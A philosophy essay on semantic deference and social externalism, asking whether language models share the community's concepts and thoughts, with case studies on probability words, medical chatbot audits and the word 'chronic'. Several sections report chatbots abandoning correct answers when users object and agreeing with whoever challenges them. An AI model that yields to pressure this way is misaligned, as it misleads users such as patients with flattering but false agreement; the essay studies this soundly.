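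Another case is a rebel who believes that experts are cogs in a machinery of repression. She refuses to defer to them and thinks we should get our knowledge from something like Wikipedia, where everybody is equal. She still uses "arthritis" to refer to arthritis, as Cappelen and Deutsch say. But she is mainly refusing to believe the doctors. If she says they are wrong about arthritis, she presumably wants her word to refer to the same disease as theirs, or she would be changing the subject. So her case shows that sharing a concept doesn't require epistemic deference, but it is less clear that she lacks semantic deference.

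The other cases concern deference to the community. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine a linguist called N. Chomsky, a cruder version of the real Noam Chomsky, who thinks the idea of reference is absurd. He therefore never intends to use a new word to refer to the same thing as the person he learned it from. In a second version, he also denies that languages exist. This shows at most that a speaker needn't have an intention that he would describe using the word "reference". A philosopher who argues that nobody has intentions still intends to catch his train. Similarly, N. Chomsky may intend to talk about the same woman as his neighbour, despite his views on reference.

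Alfred the anarchist is a better counterexample. He has read *Naming and Necessity*, understands what a deferential intention is, and has trained himself not to have one. When he asks his neighbour about the noise at night, she says that her new baby, Alpha, often wakes up. Alfred then says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much." He seems to refer to the baby, even though in the example he lacks the intention to defer, not just the belief that he defers.

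However, Alfred already knows about the baby in another way, since she keeps him awake. He could be using "Alpha" as his own name for the child he hears through the wall. Suppose instead that he has only a name. He overhears "Feynman was brilliant" and asks "Who was Feynman?" He wants to know about the person the speaker was talking about, which is very close to intending to use the name as the speaker did. If he has no such aim, it is less obvious that his question is about Feynman. So Alfred's case shows that a speaker can do without an intention about words when he has some other way of thinking about the thing, which ignorant speakers often lack.

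One might reply that Alfred defers in his behaviour, whatever he thinks or says. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that nobody has specified which behaviour counts as deferring. If somebody did, Alfred could find out, avoid that behaviour and compensate in other ways. They conjecture that no cluster of behaviour is necessary for reference, just as no cluster of beliefs is.

How convincing this is depends on what Alfred does instead of deferring. Suppose his neighbour tells him that Alpha is the dog and the baby is called Beth. If he ignores every correction and goes on calling the baby "Alpha", he begins to look like Kripke's man with the aardvark, who has given an old name a new use. If he finds some other way to keep his use in line with hers, a defender of deference can say that this is what they meant by deference. Cappelen and Deutsch are probably right that no fixed list of actions is required,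 but it doesn't follow that Alfred could be insensitive to everything his neighbour says and still be using her name.

### "Madagascar"

Kripke included the intention because Gareth Evans had pointed out that names sometimes change their reference by accident. "Madagascar" once applied to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and used it for the island. A chain of uses leads from our word back to the mainland, yet we refer to the island. Kripke answered that a present intention to refer to the island can override the earlier intention to preserve the reference.

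Cappelen and Deutsch first reply that a chain may continue by default even if a contrary intention can break it, as the aardvark example suggested. Similarly, a standing order at a bank continues each month unless you decide to cancel it.

Their second reply is that Polo never decided to use the name differently from the local people. He meant to use it as they did but was confused about what they were referring to. So the reference changed even though he had the intention that was supposed to preserve it. Wanting to talk about something in front of you also doesn't always change what a name refers to. Someone who sees Jones in the distance, takes him for Smith and says "Smith is smoking a pipe" wants to talk about the man she sees, but Kripke himself held that her word "Smith" still refers to Smith. Cappelen and Deutsch suggest that a name's reference may change gradually, as enough speakers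 come to use it for something new.

Pure externalists also have to explain why "Madagascar" now refers to the island, because our use of the name has causal links to both the mainland and the island. Evans's idea of a dominant source of information offers one explanation, since the island became the source of most of what people said about Madagascar. Cappelen and Deutsch don't give a general account and think it would be a mistake to expect one. They quote Timothy Williamson, who says that causal relations bind together the different events in the history of a word, as they do for a tree or a society, and that the events needn't share any feature. Pure externalism denies that there is any one attitude every speaker must have, but Cappelen and Deutsch allow that speakers' attitudes and intentions play some part.

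### What Burge and Putnam required

Cappelen and Deutsch say that philosophers have misread Burge and Putnam as requiring deference. As an example, they quote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that we "defer to the experts with regard to what exactly we are thinking about."

Burge's text mostly supports Cappelen and Deutsch. Burge keeps the patient's physically described dispositions the same in both communities, including how he would respond to a doctor. His readiness to accept correction therefore can't explain why his beliefs differ. Cappelen and Deutsch add that a name would have worked equally well as an example. Max knows only that Alfred is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had received the name and done the same job, everything in Max's head could have been the same, but he would have been thinking about the twin.

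However, deference could still be a condition that the patient meets in both communities. He "relinquishes his view" when the doctor corrects him, and perhaps he has the community's concept only if he is prepared to do so. Later in the 1979 paper, Burge mentions the patient's willingness to let an authority settle the matter, and takes this to suggest that he is willing to have his words taken in the normal way. This is closer to deference than Cappelen and Deutsch's account of the paper suggests. But a sign that someone uses a word in the normal way needn't be a condition for doing so. The sofa sceptic in Burge's 1986 paper rejects what everyone else says sofas are and still has beliefs about sofas, so it is hard to see how Burge could have required people to accept others' rulings.

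Other remarks by Burge also suggest that sharing a concept doesn't require deference. In *Other Bodies*, which draws a parallel conclusion from Putnam's Twin Earth story, he traces the difference between two people's thoughts mainly to their physical environments. Their social environments, meaning the mental states of their fellows and the conventional meanings of words, mediate this influence. His explanation doesn't mention any attitude they take towards their fellows. In a later postscript to the 1979 paper, he said that he had always thought the physical environment more fundamental than the social one, and had concentrated on the social because people were less likely to notice its role. A person doesn't have to defer to water for it to affect what she thinks about, so if the community is another part of her environment, perhaps she needn't defer to it either.

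Cappelen and Deutsch are right that Putnam doesn't say each ring wearer must have a particular attitude towards jewellers, but they go slightly too far. They say that when he describes ring wearers as relying on a special group of speakers, he means only that they rely on them to find out whether something is gold. But in the same passage he says that the community divides the labour of knowing and employing the parts of the "meaning" of "gold", so he is making a claim about meaning as well as about testing rings.

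### The case for deference

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, whom Cappelen and Deutsch quote, defend deference to the community without mentioning experts. On their account, when we acquire a concept that others already have, we aim to use it with its existing reference. They say we can model this as recognising that others use the concept and wanting to use the same one, though they think this description makes it sound too intellectual. This aim explains why the reference usually stays the same, and they say that a change of reference would mean that an intention had failed.

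This fits "Madagascar" better than Cappelen and Deutsch suggest. Polo intended to use the name as the local people did, but he didn't carry out that intention. But Sainsbury and Tye then need to say what success would have been. If success is just using the name with the same reference, something other than the intention, such as the causal links, has to explain what makes the reference the same.

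Perhaps the community's usage affects what a speaker means only because of some fact about the speaker. Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation* argues that what someone means can depend on how others use a word even if facts about her explain why it does. This is a natural way to defend a deference requirement. Kripke's man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't mean the Emperor by it, and something about him must explain why. A pure externalist can agree that his decision to use the name for his aardvark explains this, and say that people who have made no such decision need nothing further to share the community's meaning.

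François Recanati, another defender of deference, distinguishes between complete and incomplete understanding of a word. This suggests that people who understand a word incompletely must defer to those who understand it completely. Cappelen and Deutsch say that their counterexamples work equally well against this requirement, because a speaker can also be wrong about who understands the word better, or refuse to defer to that person. They add that externalists shouldn't talk about "complete" understanding, since it implies that some special set of beliefs is required. Burge said that notions such as incomplete understanding carry "little theoretical weight" in his argument. A defender could drop the word "complete" and say only that some people know better than others what a word applies to, but she would still have to account for the rebel and Alfred.

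### Concepts that other people store

O'Madagain, in *Outsourcing Concepts*, offers a reason why people would have deferential concepts. His example is Ned, who thinks narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. If Ned can't identify narcolepsy, it is puzzling how he can think about it and why he would need the concept. Beliefs are supposed to help people act on their desires, and a belief about something Ned can't identify seems useless.

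O'Madagain rejects the common answer that Ned's concept amounts to "whatever the experts mean by 'narcolepsy'". Like Burge, he points out that Ned may deny that he was thinking about words at all. Young children can also learn that electricity is dangerous before they have any concept of meaning. And if Ned can accept the same thought that his doctor rejects, then on this view the doctor would have to think of narcolepsy as whatever she herself means by the word, which is absurd.

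O'Madagain compares deference to looking something up. He borrows an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that when a man called Otto writes directions in a notebook and follows them, part of his memory is in the notebook. Suppose a neighbour tells you that artichokes cure arthritis, and you know only that artichokes are some kind of vegetable. You can ask the grocer which ones they are, and the grocer's ability to recognise artichokes then does the same job for your belief as your own ability would have done. You have to wait for the information, but you sometimes have to wait for your own memory too, as when a name is on the tip of your tongue. You could not do this with an Uzbek sentence you didn't understand at all, even if you were sure it was true.

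The benefit is that a community can store more. O'Madagain imagines a doctor, Delilah, and a horticulturalist, Harriet, memorising an encyclopaedia of herbal remedies in which each entry links a disease with a plant. If they start from opposite ends, they remember twice as many entries between them as if they had learned the same ones. If Delilah also doesn't bother to learn what the plants are, and Harriet doesn't bother with the diseases, each can remember twice as many entries, so together they remember four times as many. This assumes that each concept takes up memory separately in every entry. In practice Delilah would need to learn what nettles are only once, however many entries mention them, so the saving would be smaller. Dividing the learning would still save memory, which explains why doctors needn't be able to recognise every pill they prescribe.

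This account conflicts with pure externalism less than it seems to. O'Madagain defines a deferential belief as one in which other people's minds fix the content of some of the terms, and a pure externalist can accept that such beliefs exist. They disagree over his claim that deferring to someone more or less entails automatically accepting that person's authority. The rebel doesn't accept the grocer's authority and won't ask him which vegetables are artichokes, so on O'Madagain's account it is hard to see how the grocer's knowledge could help make her belief useful. But if she says "artichokes are poisonous", she still seems to have said something false about artichokes. So O'Madagain may have explained how a belief we only partly understand can guide what we do, but not what makes our words refer.

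### What follows for language models

If either requirement holds in full, models are unlikely to share the community's concepts. A base model trained only to continue text gives no sign of wanting to refer to whatever rheumatologists refer to. But the requirement for experts is too strong for people as well, since it would exclude the rebel and perhaps anyone who talks about quotation after the plane crash. Applying it to models would hold them to a standard that some human speakers don't meet.

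If the community requirement is only the weaker one, which N. Chomsky could meet without knowing it, then whether a model shares the community's concepts depends on what goes on inside the model and how it responds to other people's usage. A chatbot that adopts a user's correction about a name does some of what Alfred would have to do to keep using his neighbour's word. A base model has no chance to respond to corrections during training, although it might continue a conversation in which a character responds to one.

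If pure externalism is true, the missing deferential intention is no obstacle, and it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the system is a base model or a chatbot. But Ostertag is too quick to conclude that there would then be no other obstacle, because training still has to be the right kind of causal link. Cappelen and Deutsch don't define the right kind and doubt that anyone could without using words like "refer". Their human examples don't help much, because the people in them have many other intentions. Alfred doesn't intend to defer to his neighbour, but he wants the baby to stop screaming, and he is complaining about her to somebody. A person who refers without one particular intention doesn't show that a system with no intentions could refer.

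A pure externalist could reply that the other intentions are unnecessary too, since reference passes along the chain whatever the speaker wants. To show this, she would need an example of someone who has no intentions but whose words clearly refer. A man who mumbles about arthritis in his sleep comes close, but he learned the word while awake, when he presumably had the relevant intentions.

O'Madagain thinks a belief is something that turns a desire into action, which sets a different test for the model's own beliefs, if it has any. A model trained only on text may know a great deal about artichokes without being able to pick one out. A chatbot that can place orders online could still have some sent to a user who wants to cure arthritis, and the grocer would pick them out, as he does for a person who has never seen one. But the desire to cure the arthritis is the user's, and it is an open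 question whether the chatbot wants anything.

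## What models' behaviour shows about whose usage they follow

Alfred the anarchist needs some way to keep his use of "Alpha" in line with his neighbour's, whether or not he defers to her. Researchers can partly test whether a language model has a way to do this by studying its behaviour, without first deciding whether models have intentions.

Suppose a chatbot prints that arthritis affects the joints. If it follows doctors' usage, it should keep to this when nobody has challenged it, and it should change its use of the word if a rheumatologist points out a real misuse, but not because a user with a sore thigh insists that the pain is arthritis. The combination matters more than any one of these behaviours, because a system can show some of them without distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. A printed dictionary keeps to the standard meaning whatever anyone objects, and a program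 that agrees with whoever spoke last accepts a rheumatologist's corrections along with everybody else's.

A chatbot also usually can't check who is typing, and anybody can write "I'm a rheumatologist". People have the same problem on the telephone, but they can often recognise an expert from how she explains things.

### Objections and redefinitions

Research that Stone and Stojnić cite suggests that chatbots do worst at withstanding objections. When a chatbot gives up a correct answer under challenge, this looks like bad epistemic deference, but it is less clear that its words have come to mean what the user means by them.

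If the user objects, "No, I have it in my thigh", and the chatbot prints "You're right, arthritis can also affect the thigh", it may have changed its claim about the disease or adopted the user's usage of the word. Or training on people's ratings may have made it more likely to agree when a user sounds annoyed. Further questions could help separate these possibilities. If the chatbot then prints that the user must have an inflamed joint in his thigh, the word has kept its ordinary meaning and the claim has become absurd. If it prints that muscle pain counts as arthritis too, it has probably adopted his usage. If it prints either, depending on how he phrases the question, it was probably just agreeing with him.

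The concession normally ends with the conversation, and in the next one the chatbot will again write that arthritis affects the joints. Similarly, a shop assistant with orders never to argue might agree with a customer that people can get arthritis in the thigh, then use the word as doctors do when he gets home. We wouldn't say that the word changed its meaning for him when he agreed. However, the shop assistant knows that he is humouring the customer, and the chatbot's concession doesn't show whether it has anything like that knowledge.

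A user can also change a word's meaning openly, for example by writing "For the rest of this conversation, use 'arthritis' for any rheumatoid ailment." A model that goes along with this is still following the community's practice, because English speakers let one another stipulate meanings, as lawyers do at the start of a contract. A good test would also check whether the model applies the stipulation only where it holds. If the user then writes "My aunt's doctor told her she has arthritis. Where might it hurt?", the answer should be about joints, since the doctor never agreed to the new definition. A model that suggests the thigh is wrongly applying the user's definition to the doctor's word.

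Some words already have more than one authority, so nobody needs to redefine them to test whose usage a model follows. One example is "fruit", which Engelhardt (2019) discusses in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* (a DoLL is a division of linguistic labour). Botanists count tomatoes as fruit. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court decided that they were vegetables for import tax, and the European Union's legal category of fruit includes carrots. A competent speaker answers a botany student and an importer differently. A model that gave both of them the botanist's answer would be using a correct definition of "fruit" but following the wrong authority for the importer.

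### How likely is "likely"?

Words for probability allow a more exact comparison, because people can put numbers on them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including small open ones such as Mistral-7B as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times for each one how probable the event it described was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

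On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. One might expect the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" to add up to 100%, so that if "likely" meant 80%, "unlikely" would mean 20%. The models' averages for this pair come closer to that, adding up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people's.

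Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was self-consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by about 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25, and four of the models, all small, did worse.

Kejriwal (2026) had made a starker claim in the press in February. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* gave the example that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance while a human reader takes it to mean something closer to 65%. The study behind the article, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, ERNIE-4 from the Chinese company Baidu, and two small Llama models, so the February headline was about models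 that were already old.

Tang and colleagues put 17 expressions of probability into short sentences. For example, they gave a model the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable it thought this was. They compared the answers with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the people's median. Its answers differed significantly from theirs for 12 of the 17 expressions, but not for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even".

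This design mixes what a word means with what a model has learned about the world. Someone who hears that a museum is likely to get crowded at weekends may put the chance at 90%, because she knows what museums are like. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues describe, found that models give the same expression a higher number when it comes with a statement they rate as true, and that this effect was much smaller in people. Petridis and colleagues avoided the problem by presenting the expressions without any statement. The models' figures for "likely" and "probable" were closer to people's than their figures for "unlikely" and "improbable" were, though Petridis and colleagues regard this difference as only suggestive.

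### A different meaning or a mistake?

Burge would ask whether a model that treats "likely" as an 80% chance means something different by the word or is mistaken about the word it shares with us. His patient was mistaken because doctors did not apply "arthritis" to the thigh. The model would be similarly mistaken only if its use of "likely" allowed something that English rules out, which is doubtful. Nobody is an expert on "likely" as rheumatologists are on arthritis, and "Rain is likely" seems true whether the chance is 65% or 80%.

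A third possibility is that the 15-point gap exists because the model and the survey's respondents mean the same thing by a vague word but think of different typical cases. Two people asked how tall a tall man is may answer 185 and 190 centimetres without either being mistaken or meaning something different by "tall". If a gap of 15 points were enough for a difference in meaning, many of the 123 respondents wouldn't share a meaning with one another either.

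The gap can still mislead people. If a chatbot calls a side effect "unlikely" when it would put the chance at 25%, and a patient takes that to mean 15%, she will be too confident that she will avoid it, even if the sentence is true. Petridis and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the model's estimates were perfectly accurate.

Some of the models' answers were plainly mistakes. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, the small model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often anyone would type the text of the question. In one trial GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" 90%. Its explanation shows that it misunderstood the question, so the answer isn't evidence that it uses "impossible" to mean "nearly sure". A number is evidence about a word only if the model understood what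 the researcher was asking.

How a model uses the words may therefore be better evidence than what it reports about them. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measured heights and asked it to choose an expression, from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not", for the chance that the next height would be below 99. GPT-4 did better than random guessing, but when they raised the probability step by step, it often chose the same expression throughout. Calling both a 70% and a 95% chance "likely" is accurate but unhelpful when "almost certain" is available for the second. A person who always did this would seem to have an incomplete understanding of how English speakers grade their confidence. Burge's case suggests that she would still be using the same words as other speakers, with the same meanings.

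Kejriwal suggests that models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training data. If so, a model fails to follow the community because it follows too many speakers at once. But this doesn't seem to explain the models' answers for "possible". People divide over that word, some giving answers near 0 and others near 50, with an average of 37. The models' average is instead close to one of the two human answers, as if they followed the usage of one group of speakers, though survey answers may not reflect how people use the word when they write.

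### Wrong answers in ordinary words

A model can also use a word correctly and be wrong about the subject. In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of chatbots' medical answers in BMJ Open. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI ten questions in each of five areas (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, and 19.6% as highly problematic.

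The researchers questioned the chatbots in February 2025, and the models behind them have changed a great deal since. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) explains that they also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. This included answers that were incomplete or balanced science against quackery, so an answer could be among the 49.6% without containing a falsehood.

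Still, many of the answers evidently did, but this is no reason to think their words had departed from their ordinary meanings. To rate an answer about stem cells as wrong, the experts had to take "stem cells" to mean stem cells. If the phrase had meant something else, the answer might have been true of that thing, and the experts' complaint would have been about word choice. Likewise, the patient's sentence about his thigh is false because "arthritis" in it means arthritis.

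*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a small study of one wrist injury, found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of these answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 gave none. The studies of older and newer chatbots asked different questions, so their figures aren't comparable. But if false statements changed what words meant, each improvement in a chatbot's accuracy would also change the meanings of its words, and an old answer and its correction would be about different injuries.

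This argument weakens if a model's errors are bizarre enough. If a model printed that vaccines are a kind of hat and that people plant them in spring, we would start to wonder whether its "vaccine" was our word. The audit found nothing close to that. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and the rest of their answers contained enough ordinary information for experts to see where they went wrong.

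### Doctors, patients and "chronic"

Followers of the inheritance argument often write as if a model's training text came from one community with one set of experts. This is easy to assume with "arthritis", because laypeople accept that doctors know best what it covers. It is harder to assume with "chronic". Doctors use the word for how long a condition lasts, and usually count pain as chronic after about three months. Some patients, especially in Britain, use it for how bad something is, and will describe one night's pain or a bad meal as chronic.

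Suppose a man types "I've had chronic back pain since Tuesday." He may have misunderstood a medical word, like Burge's patient, and will stop using it that way if someone corrects him. Or he may speak a variety of English in which "chronic" means terrible, and will rightly reply that everyone knows what he meant. His sentence is false in the first case and may well be true in the second, even though his words and his pain are the same.

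The training text contains both uses, and counting them wouldn't show which one a model follows. Even if patients' complaints outnumbered medical articles by a hundred to one, the model could use the medical sense when continuing an article and the patients' sense when continuing a complaint. Here, "since Tuesday" nearly rules out the medical sense. If a chatbot replies "Your pain isn't chronic", that is true by doctors' usage but perhaps false by the user's. A good doctor would avoid the problem by telling him that three days of severe pain isn't what she calls chronic.

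Later training adds other people's preferences. A company decides whether doctors or laypeople rate medical answers, and what instructions they get. If the raters prefer the textbook sense of "chronic", the chatbot will tend to use the word that way even with patients who don't. This may be good for safety, since a patient who says she has chronic pain when she means severe pain could otherwise get advice meant for people who have been in pain for years. But the company would be making that choice, and the patient may not know about it.

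The language of a conversation also affects whose usage a model follows. When Tang and colleagues translated their questions into Chinese, GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points, and its median for "we doubt" moved by 40. Part of this may come from translation, since Chinese may have no exact match for "we doubt". Still, the shifts suggest that no single community's usage sets the model's numbers, and that a sentence and its translation can draw on different groups of writers.

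### Who gets to correct whom

Engelhardt thinks philosophers have been too optimistic about how communities divide linguistic labour. In Putnam's examples, people who know little rely on people who know more. Engelhardt argues that people also defer to those with power, and that talk of "experts" hides this.

His best evidence is the Supreme Court's ruling on tomatoes. Customs officers would still have taxed tomatoes as vegetables even if lobbyists had bribed the judges, and even if every botanist and most legal scholars had persuaded nearly everyone that tomatoes should count as fruit for tax purposes. So the judges' usage settled the legal meaning because of their position, regardless of how much they knew.

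He then extends the argument from law to society at large. He says that if a norm allows members of a group to correct other people's use of a word, then deference for that word goes to the group. He thinks sexism and racism have established such norms for nearly all words, and points to the habit of explaining things to people who know more about them. The writer Rebecca Solnit describes a man at a party who lectured her about an important new book that she had written. Engelhardt concludes that in English, semantic deference for nearly all words goes to socially dominant speakers.

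This goes too far. Engelhardt mentions men who aren't gynaecologists correcting female gynaecologists about the word "vulva". If speakers really deferred to such men about this word, the men's usage would determine its meaning and their corrections would be right. In fact they are wrong, which is why they are outrageous. People may expect a man to correct a woman, and let him do so, without his usage having any authority over the word. Engelhardt allows that other norms can override the ones he describes, and the norm of deferring to medical experts presumably does so here.

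The legal case survives this objection and fits chatbots well. The people who rate a chatbot's answers can correct it because a company pays them to, and the company's instructions settle disagreements between them. Some raters know their subject well, but if the instructions told them to mark down every answer that called a tomato a fruit, the chatbot would come to avoid calling it one, whatever botanists thought. Cappelen and Deutsch would add that none of this requires the chatbot or anyone else to defer. Engelhardt's question about whose usage counts, and why, would still need an answer.

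### A record of a language

Companies' preferences matter less for a base model, whose outputs no one has rated yet. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, argues that scientists could use language models to study a public language, meaning the language of a community rather than the one in a single speaker's head. He sets aside the changes that companies make to produce friendlier or more cautious text.

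Grindrod uses "model" in the usual scientific sense of a thing that stands in for something else so that scientists can investigate it. After the First World War, for example, researchers used a pair of equations to represent the numbers of predators and prey in the Adriatic. He argues that the conventions of a language belong to a group and have to show up in what its members write. The best place to look for them is therefore a very large record of many people's writing, and a network that captures the regularities in such a record will capture the conventions among them. He admits that it will also capture much else, including facts about the world, and that working out which parts of a network correspond to which conventions is a task for later research.

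Noam Chomsky has long objected that public languages are too ill-defined to study. People count Dutch and German as two languages, although some dialects of German are closer to Dutch than to other German dialects. Grindrod replies that economists can study wages in the north of England without an exact boundary for the north. He also mentions Ruth Millikan's suggestion that a public language is a tangle of overlapping conventions that cluster in particular communities. Her view suits "chronic", since English can contain both conventions and we needn't choose between them.

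If Grindrod is right, base models reflect the community's usage very closely. This supports the view that the text they produce has borrowed meaning, but it does little to show that models are members of the community, just as equations that model fish populations in the Adriatic aren't fish. A faithful record of usage also includes complaints about arthritis in the thigh, which show that some people write this way. To learn that these people are wrong, one has to notice that they change their minds when doctors correct them, and that doctors don't change theirs when patients correct them. Some of these exchanges are in the training text too, so a network might learn from them to treat the two groups differently.

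### When people learn words from models

Models can also influence the community's usage, which so far has been the fixed standard for judging them. People now read a great deal of text that models have produced, and some of it affects how they write. The best-known example is "delve", which became far more common in the abstracts of biomedical papers after ChatGPT appeared. Much of that increase presumably came from researchers who used chatbots to draft or polish their abstracts, though others may have picked the word up from reading. Either way, the word's meaning did not change.

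A change in meaning would be harder to detect. Words like "unlikely" could plausibly change, because their meanings are vague and people learn them from examples. If millions of people read chatbot prose that uses "unlikely" for slightly higher chances than they are used to, they might come to understand the word that way too. Nobody seems to have shown that this is happening. But Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that their human figures come from studies much older than current models, so some of the gap they found could reflect changes in how people understand these words.

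If models did shift a word's meaning, it wouldn't follow that they belong to the linguistic community. A misprint in a popular dictionary or a traveller's misunderstanding of "Madagascar" could have the same effect, because people take up the new use. It would be different if a model's own sentences counted as part of the usage that fixes the meaning, as a doctor's do. Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that chatbots belong to our speech community seems to imply that they should count. That would be odd, since one company's system can produce more sentences in a day than all the world's rheumatologists do in their careers, and its usage might then outweigh that of the people who treat the disease.

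Suppose chatbots began to apply "arthritis" to ailments of the thigh. As long as patients and doctors kept to the old use, the chatbots' sentences would be false, both on Burge's view and on the view that the text has borrowed meaning. If people copied the chatbots and doctors stopped correcting the mistake, the word's meaning would shift, and the same sentences would be true when chatbots produced them again. Meanwhile, developers would train new models on text that earlier models had produced, so the models would increasingly follow a usage they had helped to create.

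## Do shared words give a model shared thoughts?

A chatbot could use "arthritis" exactly as rheumatologists do and still have no thoughts about arthritis or anything else. Segal distinguishes weak consumerism, the thesis that a layperson and a rheumatologist mean the same thing by the word, from strong consumerism, the further thesis that they express the same beliefs with it. The step from the first to the second seems small because nobody doubts that the layperson has beliefs.

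Social externalism explains which contents a person's attitudes have, assuming she has some. Similarly, a law that all bank accounts in France are in euros determines the currency of any account there but doesn't give anyone an account.

People now say things like "the chatbot thinks I have a rash", but that is weak evidence that chatbots have beliefs. Burge relied on ordinary talk too, but he used it to decide which belief the patient had, when it was already clear that he had one. Ordinary talk is a worse guide to whether something has beliefs at all, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

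Burge also did not try to explain what makes something a thinker. Rupert (2007) notes that although Burge and Putnam both emphasise social factors, neither offers a naturalistic account of mental content, which would, roughly, explain how a state comes to be about something without assuming any meaning at the start. Anyone who wants to show that a model shares our thoughts therefore needs a second theory alongside social externalism, such as the one Patrick Butlin supplied in 2021.

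### A triage chatbot and GPT-3

Butlin compared GPT-3, a base model from 2020, with an imaginary chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. Both take in and produce only text. He argued that the chatbot could have the concepts needed to understand us and that GPT-3 could not, because their functions differ.

On his view, representing something is a kind of job. The sentence "My skin is red" has the job of conveying that the speaker's skin is red. It can do this only when the speaker's skin is red, so that is the condition under which the sentence is true. The parts of a system get their jobs from the job of the whole. So if we know what a system is supposed to do, we can ask what information it would need, and so get a fair idea of what its internal states represent.

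The medical chatbot is supposed to reach the right diagnosis. It would most likely do so by building up a record of the patient during the conversation, for example that he has a red patch on his calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is wrong, the diagnosis probably will be too. Butlin concludes that such a system could represent skin and rashes, although it has only received text.

Butlin thinks GPT-3 needs to represent only words and their patterns, because its task is to continue a text in a likely way. It correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without any helpful context. But if it correctly prints that Richard I was king of England before John, it may represent that John succeeded Richard, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions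 too.

In his view, using GPT-3 to answer questions doesn't help, because only proper functions determine what a system represents. An artefact's proper function is the performance that guided people in making or modifying it, as opposed to a use that somebody finds for it later, such as holding a door open with a heavy dictionary. He argues that only proper functions count because when we explain behaviour by what a system represents, we appeal to a disposition that some earlier process of selection shaped.

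The argument about the chatbot seems better than the one about GPT-3. A bookmaker's job is to set profitable odds, but to do it he has to keep track of which horses are lame. Similarly, a network whose only job is to predict words might do it best by representing kings and their successors, since one fact about them is relevant to thousands of sentences. If so, Butlin's own method of considering what information a system needs gives no reason to think the network represents only words.

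### Content, cognitive significance and conception

For a chatbot to share our concepts, its representations must also match ours in some way. Butlin distinguishes three ways in which concepts can match or differ: content, cognitive significance and conception. He uses "content" more narrowly than most, to mean what a concept refers to. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance if the thinker can tell without further thought that they refer to the same thing. The patient who learns "arthrite" in France and doesn't connect it with "arthritis" has two concepts with the same content but different cognitive significance. A conception is the information someone attaches to a concept. A Leibniz scholar has a much richer conception of Leibniz than other people do, but they can still understand her when she talks about him.

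The chatbot's conception of a headache would be odd, because it has textbook knowledge of headaches but can't have one. Butlin treats this as a form of incomplete understanding, which social externalism allows. The usual human form is the reverse, as with Burge's patient, who has arthritis but lacks the textbook knowledge.

Butlin also requires the system's representations to recombine. If it can represent that some skin is red and a plant is green, it must also be able to represent that the skin is green and the plant is red. A more demanding version, which he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, requires a thinker to be able to form new combinations without being prompted by something in front of it. A medical chatbot would meet this demand by guessing that a rash might be shingles and choosing a question to test the guess. Butlin was writing about future systems, but current chatbots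 can discuss green skin and red plants, and some will work through several possible diagnoses before they answer. This is good evidence of the ability, though the requirement concerns the internal states that produce the sentences.

He then considers three accounts of how a community's usage reaches a person's concepts, and argues that each would also cover chatbots:

- Perhaps a person defers to experts by being ready to change her use of a word to follow theirs. Butlin imagines a chatbot that calls a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo", receives a correction, and stops.
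- Laura and François Schroeter think that speakers share a concept because they take it for granted that they are all talking about the same thing. Someone who first reads about "prairie style" architecture does this with whatever the author had in mind.
- Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan think that a concept is about whatever its user tracks with it, including by listening to other people. If I only know that a curlew is nearby when you tell me, I am still tracking curlews. A chatbot could track headaches through what patients type.

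The first account now looks less favourable to chatbots than it did in 2021. Butlin expected them to follow expert usage because resisting it would make them perform badly, but a chatbot that gives way to any objection isn't following experts. The third account has trouble with a state that becomes active whenever a patient types "I have a headache", because that state tracks the typing more closely than the headache. Butlin can reply that the chatbot's function is to diagnose patients, but then its link to other speakers isn't enough without that function.

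### Could it have a concept of red?

Some philosophers think that nobody can have the ordinary concept of red without having seen red. Butlin replies with Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Derek Ball argued that if "red" expresses a concept that English speakers share, Mary can acquire it by reading. An opponent could say there are two concepts of red and Mary has only one. Butlin objects that Mary and the rest of us might then be expressing different thoughts when we say that seeing red is a conscious experience. And even if there are two concepts, the one Mary has seems to be enough to understand "Rashes are typically red."

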